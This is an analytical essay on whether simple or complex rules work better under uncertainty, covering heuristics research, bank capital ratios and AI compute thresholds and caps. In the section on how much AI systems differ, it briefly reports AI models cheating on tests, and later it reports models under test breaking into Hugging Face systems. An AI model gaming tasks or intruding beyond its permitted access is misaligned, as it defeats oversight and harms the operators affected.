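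Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every data set and measure, but more of them beat it in particular cases. On one set of 24 portfolios, Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the equal split, but it did worse than the equal split on the measure based on guaranteed returns.

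The equal split is unusual among heuristics because its bias can't do much damage, even if the investor knows nothing about the assets. It spreads money over all of them. A blunt limit on AI lacks this protection, because a regulator who measures the wrong quantity could miss most of the danger.

### When heuristics succeed

Ecological rationality is the study of which environments a given heuristic succeeds in, and why. Its researchers don't claim that simple rules are better in general. They have identified several conditions that favour them:

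- There are few past cases for each cue. Early studies found that tallying did well with ten or fewer.
- The outcome is noisy. Tallying did well when even the best weighted sum of the cues explained no more than half the variation.
- Many of the cues are correlated. If several indicators rise and fall together, one of them carries much of the information in the rest, and separate weights for each are hard to estimate.
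- The environment is unstable, so weights that fitted last year's cases may be wrong for next year's.

A heuristic can fail even in an environment that seems to suit it. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an environment with uncorrelated cues in which take-the-best had no bias but predicted worse than a version that allowed for relationships between cues. In another environment, where every cue was as strongly related to the outcome as possible, take-the-best predicted better than that version. Variance explained nearly all the difference in both cases.

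Instability is a weaker argument for a blunt AI limit than it seems. A rule without estimated weights has no weights to go out of date, but a rule based on one quantity works only while that quantity keeps its meaning. A compute threshold, for example, loses its meaning as training becomes more efficient. A rule that counted several indicators equally would also be simple, and a change in any one of them would affect it less.

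Experience also affects how well a simple rule predicts. Retail managers often treat customers as lost if they have bought nothing for a fixed period, such as nine months. Brighton reports a study in which this rule classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, against 75% for a detailed statistical model. The rule was also more accurate for an airline, by 77% to 74%, and equally accurate for a music retailer. But experienced managers had recommended the cut-off periods, and AI regulators have no comparable experience.

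### Giving information less weight instead of discarding it

The results so far compare a heuristic with regression, but a forecaster can also choose a method between the two. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love) shows that tallying and take-the-best are extreme settings of more general models, and that these extremes are not the best settings.

Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights on the cues to minimise

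squared error on past cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights toward zero, so chance patterns in the data affect them less. In Bayesian terms, the penalty corresponds to a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the weights are small, and a larger θ makes that prior stronger.

If the forecaster already knows the direction of each cue, strengthening the prior shrinks all the weights toward zero, but the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios affect which option scores higher, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is the rule called tallying. A second model penalises the use of correlations between cues. With no penalty, it is again ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, it weights each cue by how well that cue predicts on its own, and it becomes take-the-best if the forecaster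 decides by the strongest cue alone.

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the same 20 data sets that researchers had used to argue for heuristics. An intermediate prior predicted best in all 20. For the model that leads to tallying, this was true whether it learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. They conclude that giving unreliable information less weight is better than ignoring it.

They also found that ordinary regression beat tallying when both methods were given the cue directions in advance. Some of the heuristic's earlier success therefore seems to have come from regression getting the directions wrong in small samples.

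The comparison slightly favors the intermediate models, because the best penalty strength is known only after the test, and a forecaster has to choose it beforehand. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love reduce the harm from a bad choice by pulling the weights toward the heuristic's answer instead of toward zero. If the penalty is much too strong, ridge regression does no better than guessing, while their models do about as well as the heuristic. With more data, their estimates can move away from the heuristic's answer.

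#### The reply from Gigerenzer's side

Brighton, who has worked with Gigerenzer for many years, replies that rewriting a heuristic as a Bayesian model doesn't explain why it works. In a Bayesian explanation, the heuristic works because its prior matches the structure of the environment, but under deep uncertainty nobody knows that structure. Researchers then can't identify the best possible prediction and can only compare methods by how well they predict. Some methods also predict well even though their assumptions are false. Naive Bayes, for example, assumes that cues are independent within each category, but it often predicts well when they clearly aren't.

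This is a good answer to the claim that discarding information can never be optimal, since that claim depends on a correct prior. It doesn't rebut the results on the 20 data sets. Parpart and colleagues compared methods by how well they predicted new cases, which is Brighton's own standard, and the intermediate models predicted best. Brighton also accepts that simple models don't always predict better and that other techniques reduce variance, including penalties like the one in ridge regression and averaging the predictions of several complicated models.

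This weakens the argument that a regulator with scarce data should set a blunt limit. Scarce data are a reason to distrust finely tuned weights, but the regulator can respond by letting test results or safeguards change the limit only slightly. A limit that ignores test results and safeguards entirely needs another justification, such as lower enforcement costs.

### Very large models

Despite the temperature example, a model with more parameters than data points can still predict well. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, peaking around the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

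A very large model can fit the same data in many ways, and common training methods tend to find a smooth fit among them. Prediction error still splits into bias, variance and noise, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. A long, detailed rule is therefore not necessarily fragile.

Economists disagree about whether this helps when data are scarce and noisy. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, turned 15 economic variables into as many as 12,000 predictors of the US stock market. They trained their models on as little as 12 months of data at a time and reported better results than with small models. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, replied that with so few months the forecast is just an average of the past year's returns, with more weight on recent ones. The strategy was therefore a bet that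 recent trends would continue, which happened to pay off in the historical data. When Nagel applied the method to artificial data in which trends tended to reverse, it produced the same bet and lost money.

If Nagel is right, the model used 12,000 predictors to apply what amounted to a simple rule, and it learned very little from its 12 months of data. A regulator with only a few AI incidents on record shouldn't expect a larger model to make up for the missing data.

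### A worked example of pooling

Suppose a regulator divides AI systems into many categories, such as coding agents and medical advisers, and wants to estimate the average danger of each. The true averages differ between categories with a variance of 4. Individual observations are much noisier, with a variance of 100 around their category's average. The regulator has 10 observations per category and three options:

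1. Use one estimate, the overall average, for every category. This has almost no variance, because it draws on all the data, but it ignores real differences. The expected squared error is about 4.
2. Estimate each category separately from its own 10 observations. This has no bias, but its variance is 100/10 = 10.
3. Use partial pooling, which combines the category's own average with the overall average. The best weight on the category's own average is 4/(4 + 10), or about 29%. The error is (4 × 10)/(4 + 10), or about 2.9.

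If the overall average is 50 and one category's observations average 60, partial pooling gives an estimate of about 53. The table shows how the errors change with the amount of data.

| Observations per category | One estimate for all | Separate estimates | Partial pooling | Weight on the category's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
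| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

Separate estimates are more accurate than the single estimate only when there are more than 25 observations per category. This threshold is the observation variance divided by the variance between categories. If the categories differed more, with a variance of 25 between them, the threshold would fall to four observations.

Partial pooling beats both alternatives at every sample size, but the calculation assumes that the regulator knows the two variances. With 10 observations, any weight up to about 57% on the category's own record still beats the single estimate. A regulator who thought the variance between categories was 16 instead of 4 would use a weight of 62%, and the error would be about 4.4, slightly worse than ignoring the categories. Guessing too low is safer, since an assumed variance of 1 gives an error of about 3.4. Someone who doesn't know how much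 systems differ should therefore lean towards a common rule but still give some weight to each category's own record.

A regulator who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms might set a stricter limit than these estimates suggest, but would still benefit from the more accurate estimate.

### How much AI systems differ

No AI catastrophe is on record, so every category has zero observations of the harm that most worries advocates of a cap. The regulator therefore can't estimate the overall average or the two variances from data. Partial pooling would put no weight on a category's own record, which seems to favour a single rule, but the case for any particular limit would still rest on theory about what makes a system dangerous. Less extreme incidents provide some data, but dividing the serious ones by type of system leaves only a few cases in each group.

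Tests can provide far more observations than accidents do. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan reported cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across the AI models it tested.

Even much smaller differences would be easy to detect. Suppose that models cheat in 20% of runs on average, and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between models is then 0.01, and the variance of a single run's outcome (cheating or not) averages 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by 0.01, as in the pooling example, gives a break-even point of 15 independent runs per model. With more runs, separate estimates would predict cheating better than a rule that treated all the models alike.

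However, a far more capable model that rarely cheats might do enormous damage, while a weak one that cheats constantly might be unable to do serious harm. Nobody knows how closely cheating rates track the chance of losing control of a system, and the relationship could weaken if developers trained their models to do well on the tests. Large differences in cheating rates would suggest that test results carry some information about misbehaviour, but not that they can predict the harms a cap is supposed to prevent.

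Partial pooling suggests that a regulator in this situation could set a common limit and let test results raise or lower it within a limited range. The range would widen as evidence accumulated that the tests predicted serious harm. This rule would be more complicated than a pure cap but much simpler than a separate regime for each type of system.

### A simulation of oversight rules

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) compares simple and complicated ways for an organisation to oversee an AI system. In the simulation, an investment firm receives one recommendation from an AI system and another from a process it has already validated. It follows a weighted average of the two, and an oversight policy sets the AI's weight. The adaptive policy plans ahead, updating its estimate of the AI's reliability and weighing the expected benefit against the risk. The five alternatives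 include a fixed weight, a confidence threshold, a shrinkage rule that pulls decisions back towards the validated process, and a policy based on US banking guidance on the use of models.

All six policies had the same information, and Dixon ran 100 simulations of each setting. Each score below is the credit for useful AI advice minus penalties for risk and for intervening.

| Quality of the AI | Best policy | Score | Runner-up | Score |
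|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Shrinkage | −0.0016 | Adaptive | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Adaptive | 0.0482 | Banking-style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Adaptive | 0.0557 | Banking-style | 0.0077 |
| High | Adaptive | 0.0472 | Banking-style | −0.0042 |

The simple shrinkage rule did best only where the AI was bad throughout, and constant suspicion was therefore right. This fits the idea that a heuristic succeeds when its built-in assumption matches the environment. If frontier AI is improving or its reliability varies, the result favours a policy that adjusts.

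The simulation is only weak evidence about regulation, because it models a firm deciding how far to trust one system, with no developers looking for ways around the rule. Every policy also received the same ready-made estimates of the AI's reliability, so the adaptive policy didn't have to learn a complicated set of weights from a few cases. Simple rules have their main advantage when the alternative does have to learn that way. Dixon also scored the policies on the objective that the adaptive policy was designed to maximise. When he ranked them by investment performance instead, the adaptive policy only tied for first with the simple confidence threshold.

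## Testing the claim on bank capital rules

Banking is a harder test of premise 3 than Dixon's simulation because regulators have imposed both simple and complicated capital rules on real banks, and dozens of large banks failed in the 2007–2008 crisis.

### Two ways to measure capital

A bank's capital is mainly the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. Losses on loans reduce capital first, and a bank whose losses exceed its capital can't repay everyone it owes. Regulators compare capital with assets in two ways:

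- The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets.
- The risk-weighted ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan in full and a safer one only in part.

Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, used a handful of fixed weights. The table applies them to two invented banks.

| | Weight | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | £40bn | £0 |
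| Mortgages | 50% | £40bn | £20bn |
| Corporate loans | 100% | £20bn | £80bn |
| Total assets | | £100bn | £100bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | | £40bn | £90bn |
| Capital | | £4bn | £6bn |
| Leverage ratio | | 4% | 6% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | | 10% | 6.7% |

Bank A looks safer on the risk-weighted ratio and bank B on the leverage ratio. If corporate loans lose a tenth of their value, A loses £2 billion and survives, while B loses £8 billion and fails. If mortgages lose a tenth instead, A loses £4 billion, which is all its capital, and B loses only £2 billion. The weights help only if the assets with low weights turn out to be safe.

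Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. Haldane and Madouros thought a large bank's calculations could easily involve several million parameters, some of them estimated from less than five years of data. The leverage ratio has no risk weights to estimate.

### Predicting which banks failed

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them needed government intervention or went into resolution, the official process for dealing with a failing bank. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. In a regression that included both measures, each extra percentage point on the leverage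 ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure.

This is the best-known evidence for premise 3, but it compares two fairly simple rules. Aikman and colleagues, who extended the work, point out that banks were still reporting their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which had only a few categories of risk, so the result can't show whether Basel II's elaborate models would have done worse. All the failures also came from a single crisis. If a different kind of asset had collapsed, the risk weights might have done better, as they do for the two invented banks when corporate loans lose value.

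The ranking reversed among about 8,500 US banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio on its own did not. When the regression included both measures, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures. This is because the leverage ratio divided by the risk-weighted ratio equals risk-weighted assets as a share of all assets. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must have riskier assets according to the official weights. Such banks failed more often, so the weights contained useful information in this sample.

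Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Alternatively, risk weights may work better for small banks because their risks are easier to measure.

#### Experiments with sample size

To help decide between these explanations, Haldane and Madouros tested whether a complicated model could also be worse than a simple one at predicting failures among small US banks. The complicated model combined five standard indicators of a bank's health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of the banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size.

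With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted worse than any of its indicators did alone. It was even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption did, but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone.

The result for 100 banks fits the bias-variance tradeoff, since a typical sample would contain only about five failures from which to estimate five weights. The result for 1,000 banks is less persuasive, because a regulator would not have known in advance which of the five indicators to pick. The experiment also does little to explain why the risk-weighted ratio did well among US banks, because Basel I had fixed the ratio's weights years earlier, so they could not overfit these samples.

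Another experiment used an invented asset whose volatility followed a known formula. An investor estimating that formula from past prices needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to forecast volatility better than with a much simpler version. The experiment supports using fewer parameters, but it doesn't show that a fixed limit would do as well, because even the simpler version was a statistical model that adjusted to recent price movements.

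### Simulating the capital rules

The crisis couldn't test Basel II's models, so Aikman and colleagues simulated them. They took default rates on corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011 and reshuffled them in ten-year blocks to create 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They then applied three rules to a portfolio of corporate loans like those of large UK banks:

- Basel I requires £8 of capital for every £100 of corporate loans.
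- Basel II's standardised approach requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating.
- Basel II's model-based approach estimates each rating's probability of default, here from the previous five years, and puts it into a formula. Losses should exceed the resulting capital in only one year in 1,000.

The table shows how often losses exceeded capital.

| | Model-based | Basel I | Standardised |
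|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| B-rated loans (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| CCC to C-rated loans (riskiest) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

Losses on the whole portfolio exceeded the model-based capital ten times as often as intended. The model-based rule required only about two-thirds as much capital as the simpler rules, so some of the difference is unsurprising. But when Aikman and colleagues scaled the standardised rule to require the same average capital for each rating, it still did better than the model-based rule.

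The models failed mainly because the last wave of defaults dropped out of their data after five calm years. Required capital then fell, often before the next wave arrived. After a bad year, the models set required capital too high. As a result, Basel I had fewer breaches than the models on B-rated loans, with about two-thirds as much capital.

For the riskiest loans, the models did much better than either simple rule, although they required two to three times as much capital to do so. A risk-sensitive rule is meant to require more capital for very risky loans, and Basel I's flat £8 was far too little for such loans.

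Two changes improved the models considerably. Using about 20 years of data instead of five lowered the breach rate for the whole portfolio to the intended level. The second change set a minimum estimate for each rating at half its historical default rate. With this floor, losses on loans rated AA to B never exceeded capital, and banks generally needed less capital than under the standardised approach. The official rules already included a lower floor, which Aikman and colleagues removed for the main test, so the tenfold figure exaggerates the weakness of the actual rules. The researchers suggest that regulators might use models for ordinary risks and a simple floor for extreme events, rather than replace the detailed rule with the simple one.

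The simulation also assumed that banks don't change their lending or adjust their models in response to the rules. Either response could change the ranking.

### One threshold or several

Haldane and Madouros gave a figure of more than 7% for guarding the largest banks against failure. They also estimated that a leverage ratio of around 4% would have minimised missed failures and false alarms in the crisis. The speech doesn't show how they calculated either figure, but Aikman and colleagues got a result close to the 4%. They studied 116 large banks, of which 42 failed, and found that the best cut-off was 4.15% if both error rates mattered equally. That cut-off would have flagged about 31 of the banks that failed (74%) and about 26 of those that survived (35%), so nearly half of the warnings would have been false.

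Identifying the remaining failures with the same measure would have required a much stricter threshold. Wachovia, a US bank that failed partly because of its subprime mortgages, had a leverage ratio of 5.6% before the crisis. The median survivor had a ratio of 4.7%, so a threshold high enough to flag Wachovia would also have flagged more than half of the survivors.

Aikman and colleagues compared 11 indicators on a scale where 0 means no useful information and 0.5 means perfect prediction. The leverage ratio scored 0.20, and so did a version based on the stock-market value of the bank's shares. The amount a bank had borrowed from financial institutions and markets instead of ordinary depositors also scored 0.20. The Basel I risk-weighted ratio scored 0.11. The net stable funding ratio, a complicated measure of whether a bank has enough long-term funding for assets that are hard to sell, scored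 0.07.

They also built a decision tree that asks up to four questions in order:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the market value of its shares less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from institutions and markets? If so, clear it.
4. Are its retail loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, flag it. Otherwise, clear it.

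The Swiss bank UBS, which needed state support in the crisis, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the tree flagged it at the first question despite its good results on other measures. Wachovia passed the first two questions, borrowed too much to be cleared by the third, and was cleared by the fourth. Overall, the tree flagged 82% of failures and 50% of survivors. It caught more failures than the leverage ratio alone but raised more false alarms. It is better only if a regulator gives the rate of missed failures at least about 1.9 times as much weight as the rate of false alarms.

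When Aikman and colleagues tested trees on banks that weren't used to fit them, a regression using the same measures did about as well. The trees' main advantage was that people could follow how they reached a result.

Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *The More the Merrier?*, studied combinations of measures in data on 76 large banks. Leverage was again the best single measure. But when the aim was to catch a high share of the failures, combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and the net stable funding ratio produced fewer false alarms than using any of the three alone, and each threshold could be less strict. Banks fail for different reasons, so a measure that predicts poorly by itself can still catch failures that the others miss.

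This weakens the case for a limit based on a single number. The evidence favours a short list of measures over a long one, but a regulator who most wants to avoid missing failures would do better with three measures than with one.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers start using it for control. A leverage requirement can have this effect. Suppose bank A sells its £40 billion of government bonds and lends the money to companies. Its leverage ratio remains 4%, but its risk-weighted assets double to £80 billion and its risk-weighted ratio falls from 10% to 5%. If many banks respond like this, a bank's leverage ratio will be a less reliable guide to its safety.

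Some evidence fits the law. Aikman and colleagues found that leverage predicted failure less well for the US banks in their sample, which, unlike most of the others, already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio. Buckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern across regions. The measure that a region's regulators already used predicted less well there than elsewhere.

These comparisons don't prove that banks gamed the rules. US and European banks held different assets and used different accounting standards, and splitting a sample of 76 leaves few failures in each region. The requirement might also have worked as intended. If a minimum forces the weakest banks to raise more capital, banks become more alike on that measure, and the remaining differences predict failure less well. A regulator who dropped the requirement because the prediction weakened would then be removing a rule that was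 preventing failures.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by looking at what banks did after a leverage requirement took effect. Banks gaming the rule would have shifted towards riskier assets, whereas if the rule had worked, capital would have risen without such a shift.

### The case for complexity

Regulators introduced risk weights because a rule that treats all assets alike rewards banks for choosing the riskier ones. Aikman and colleagues accept that some risks are easy to rank even if nobody can measure them precisely. A mortgage for 95% of a home's value is usually riskier than one for 25%, and a rule that ignores the difference discards reliable information. It may be better to make imperfect weights rougher than to drop them, as in Parpart and colleagues' work on heuristics.

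A complicated method can also predict better if it controls overfitting. In a Bank of England study, *Predicting Bank Distress in the UK with Machine Learning*, Suss and Treitel (2019) found that a random forest beat simpler models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data, so many of the individual trees' mistakes cancel out.

A random forest is more useful as a warning system than as a legal limit. Supervisors can look more closely at a bank it flags, even if they can't fully explain the warning, but a bank subject to a limit needs to know what will breach it. Simple rules may therefore be preferable as legal requirements even where complicated models predict better, and a regulator can use both.

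Haldane and Madouros also did not recommend using the leverage ratio alone. They thought that if either measure took priority for the largest banks, it should be the leverage ratio, but they worried about gaming and proposed putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. The risk-weighted ratio then constrains banks that buy riskier assets to get around the leverage ratio, while the leverage ratio constrains banks that exploit risk weights that are too low.

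### The leverage ratio in 2026

Regulators have kept both ratios. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), a review published in July, still justifies the leverage ratio in much the same terms as the 2012 speech. It says the ratio guards against wrong risk weights, especially where there are "complexity, small samples and uncertainties".

The review found that the leverage ratio had become more binding, meaning it more often determines how much capital a bank needs. One reason is that average risk weights have fallen, which lowers the capital banks need under the risk-weighted ratio. The Bank of England found some evidence that banks' assets had actually become safer, but banks had also expanded complex and opaque lending, where a low risk weight is more likely to be wrong.

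The other reason was a side effect of a 2019 decision. UK banks must hold a countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that the Bank can release in a downturn. The Bank raised the buffer's normal level from 1% to 2% of risk-weighted assets and reduced other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. The leverage rules include a matching buffer at 35% of that rate, so they tightened by up to 0.35 percentage points, without an offsetting reduction. The effect was largest for banks that lend mainly within the UK.

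The review proposed removing the countercyclical part of the leverage requirement. It would also raise the extra requirement for systemically important banks from 35% to 50% of its risk-weighted counterpart, and replace the 3.25% minimum with a 3% minimum plus a 0.25% buffer that the Bank could release. Suppose a bank lends only in the UK and has a systemic buffer of 1% under the risk-weighted rules. Its leverage requirement would change as follows:

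- Current rules: 3.25% + 0.35% + 0.70% = 4.30%
- Proposed rules: 3% + 0.25% + 0.50% = 3.75%

After allowing for its stress tests, the Bank of England expected the leverage ratio needed across large UK banks to fall by about 0.2 percentage points. Regulators also loosened a leverage requirement for the largest US banks in April 2026.

By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was describing the capital review as complete. According to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), the Bank estimated that its wider reforms could add £175 billion in lending capacity.

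The main complaint about the leverage ratio is that it requires as much capital for very safe assets as for risky ones. Banks that responded to the review blamed the ratio for distorting how they used their capital, and some objected that it counts their holdings of gilts (UK government bonds). Others answered that a lower requirement would mostly encourage more low-risk-weight business, such as short-term lending to investment funds, and do little for lending that raises productivity. Alexander (2026) reported in December, in *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation*, that an industry panel also doubted that relief would do much for trading in gilts.

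The UK leverage ratio is also less simple than the one in the invented example. It excludes reserves that banks hold at the central bank, and it has a minimum and two buffers, one of which depends on where each bank lends. Regulators added each feature to solve a real problem. An AI limit that starts as one number could become more complicated in the same way, so an argument for it based on simplicity may weaken over time.

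### What carries over to AI

Complicated capital rules did worst when data were scarce, and data on AI catastrophes are even scarcer. But Haldane and Madouros could compare the two simple ratios only because 37 large banks had already failed. An AI regulator has no similar record of failures to help it choose between simple measures.

Banking and AI also have rare, large losses in common. Aikman and colleagues found that model-based rules tended to do worse when extreme years accounted for more of the variation in losses. An AI rule that depended on recent incidents could become too lax after a few quiet years, just as the five-year models did. One possible remedy, based on the capital floor, is to let good test results reduce a developer's obligations, but only down to a fixed minimum.

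Developers would also have reasons to game a limit. Just as a bank can take more risk without changing its leverage ratio, a developer could try to get more dangerous capabilities from the same amount of training computation. The banking evidence therefore supports checking a second measure that would reveal this, even if the first measure predicts better on its own.

But capital also absorbs losses, which a compute cap does not. Bank A's £4 billion covers the first £4 billion of losses, whether they come from mortgages, fraud or something nobody foresaw. A leverage requirement would therefore give depositors and taxpayers some protection even if the ratio were useless for predicting failure. The regressions on failed banks test only prediction, so they leave out much of what makes capital valuable.

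If a developer trains a dangerous model below a compute cap, the cap does nothing to limit the damage. An AI rule closer to bank capital rules would reduce the harm after something goes wrong, for example by requiring developers to hold funds for compensation or to be able to shut a model down quickly. Such requirements would still protect people less reliably than bank capital does, because money can't reverse a catastrophe and a shutdown might fail.

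The two kinds of rule also treat safe firms differently. A sound bank that falls below the minimum leverage ratio can issue shares and keep growing, but a developer that reaches a compute cap can't exceed it by raising money, however safe its next model would be.

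## Choosing what an AI limit measures, and how it is revised

Premise 4 requires a simple quantity that a regulator can measure easily and that tracks the danger well enough to serve as a proxy for it. Unlike bank regulators, AI regulators have no record of failures to check the proxy against when they choose it.

How good the proxy has to be depends on whether the threshold is a trigger or a cap. Crossing a trigger brings extra duties, such as testing a model or reporting on it, while nobody may cross a cap. If a regulator sets a trigger badly, a harmless company may do some unnecessary paperwork, but a badly set cap can stop the same company from building its product at all.

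### Four tests for a proxy

A good proxy should pass four tests:

- A regulator can measure it before the harm happens.
- It rises with the danger.
- Gaming it is expensive.
- It keeps its meaning over time.

The table gives rough verdicts on five things a limit could be based on.

| | Measurable beforehand | Rises with danger | Costly to game | Keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Loosely | Fairly | No |
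| Developer revenue | Yes | Weakly | Fairly | Mostly |
| Capability test scores | Only once a model exists | Better than compute | No | Not for long |
| Deployment permissions | Yes | Only for harm after release | Partly | Yes |
| Full halt | Yes | Not needed | Only if inspectors can find hidden training | Yes |

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a detailed defence of training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as the basis for an AI limit. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing how the model works. But compute is only loosely linked to risk, through three steps that each have exceptions: more compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk. If each step had a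 correlation of 0.8, the relationships were linear and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Revenue mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply. A well-funded startup with almost no revenue could train a dangerous model, so revenue works better as a second condition that exempts small firms than as a limit on its own.

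Deployment permissions restrict who may use a model, or for what, but they don't prevent harm before release. In 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules about public release would not have applied, because the OpenAI models had not been released.

A full halt on training doesn't need a proxy for danger, because it applies to dangerous and harmless models alike. It does need a definition of training and a way to detect it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule that auditors could check fairly easily, which would require companies to use all their computing power during a pause to run existing models for outside customers.

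### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider may still train and sell it, but has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

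Officials can also correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions. A provider may contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Passing 10^25 operations is not enough to restrict a model's access to the market, which requires a decision about that particular model.

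California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025. As enacted, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies, and Singer and colleagues say it should not be the final policy.

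New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It supports that approach as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

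A 2023 US executive order set a federal compute threshold by requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

All of these thresholds trigger requirements, but none of them limits how large a model anyone may train, so they are not precedents for a cap. They do show that governments can define training compute in law and get companies to report it, which a cap would also require.

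### Proposed caps

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further and ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's trigger. Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 among the models that outside estimates put above 10^25 by mid-2024, so this cap would end frontier training as companies now practise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes compute thresholds at which development would pause. It accepts that compute measures risk only indirectly, but defends it as an objective measure that is available before anyone has built a system that might be uncontrollable.

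In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the inputs to developing them, which could include computing power. The draft would therefore leave officials to decide what to cap and at what level.

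A bound on capability growth would need a measure of capability, and the available measures quickly become unreliable as AI improves. METR's task-length measurements, for example, are unreliable above 16 hours. A bound on inputs would be easier to enforce but would have all the weaknesses of training compute as a measure.

Timing is another difficulty. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010. At that rate, the largest training run would use eight times as much compute by the time the government could set a bound.

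Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it a deployment permission. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law in early December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter limits.

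Lifland and colleagues offer a menu of limits, which they describe as tentative:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for particular purposes, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they produced with the second share.
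3. A cap on the capability of the models that companies use to automate AI research. Their best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, judged by independent assessors.

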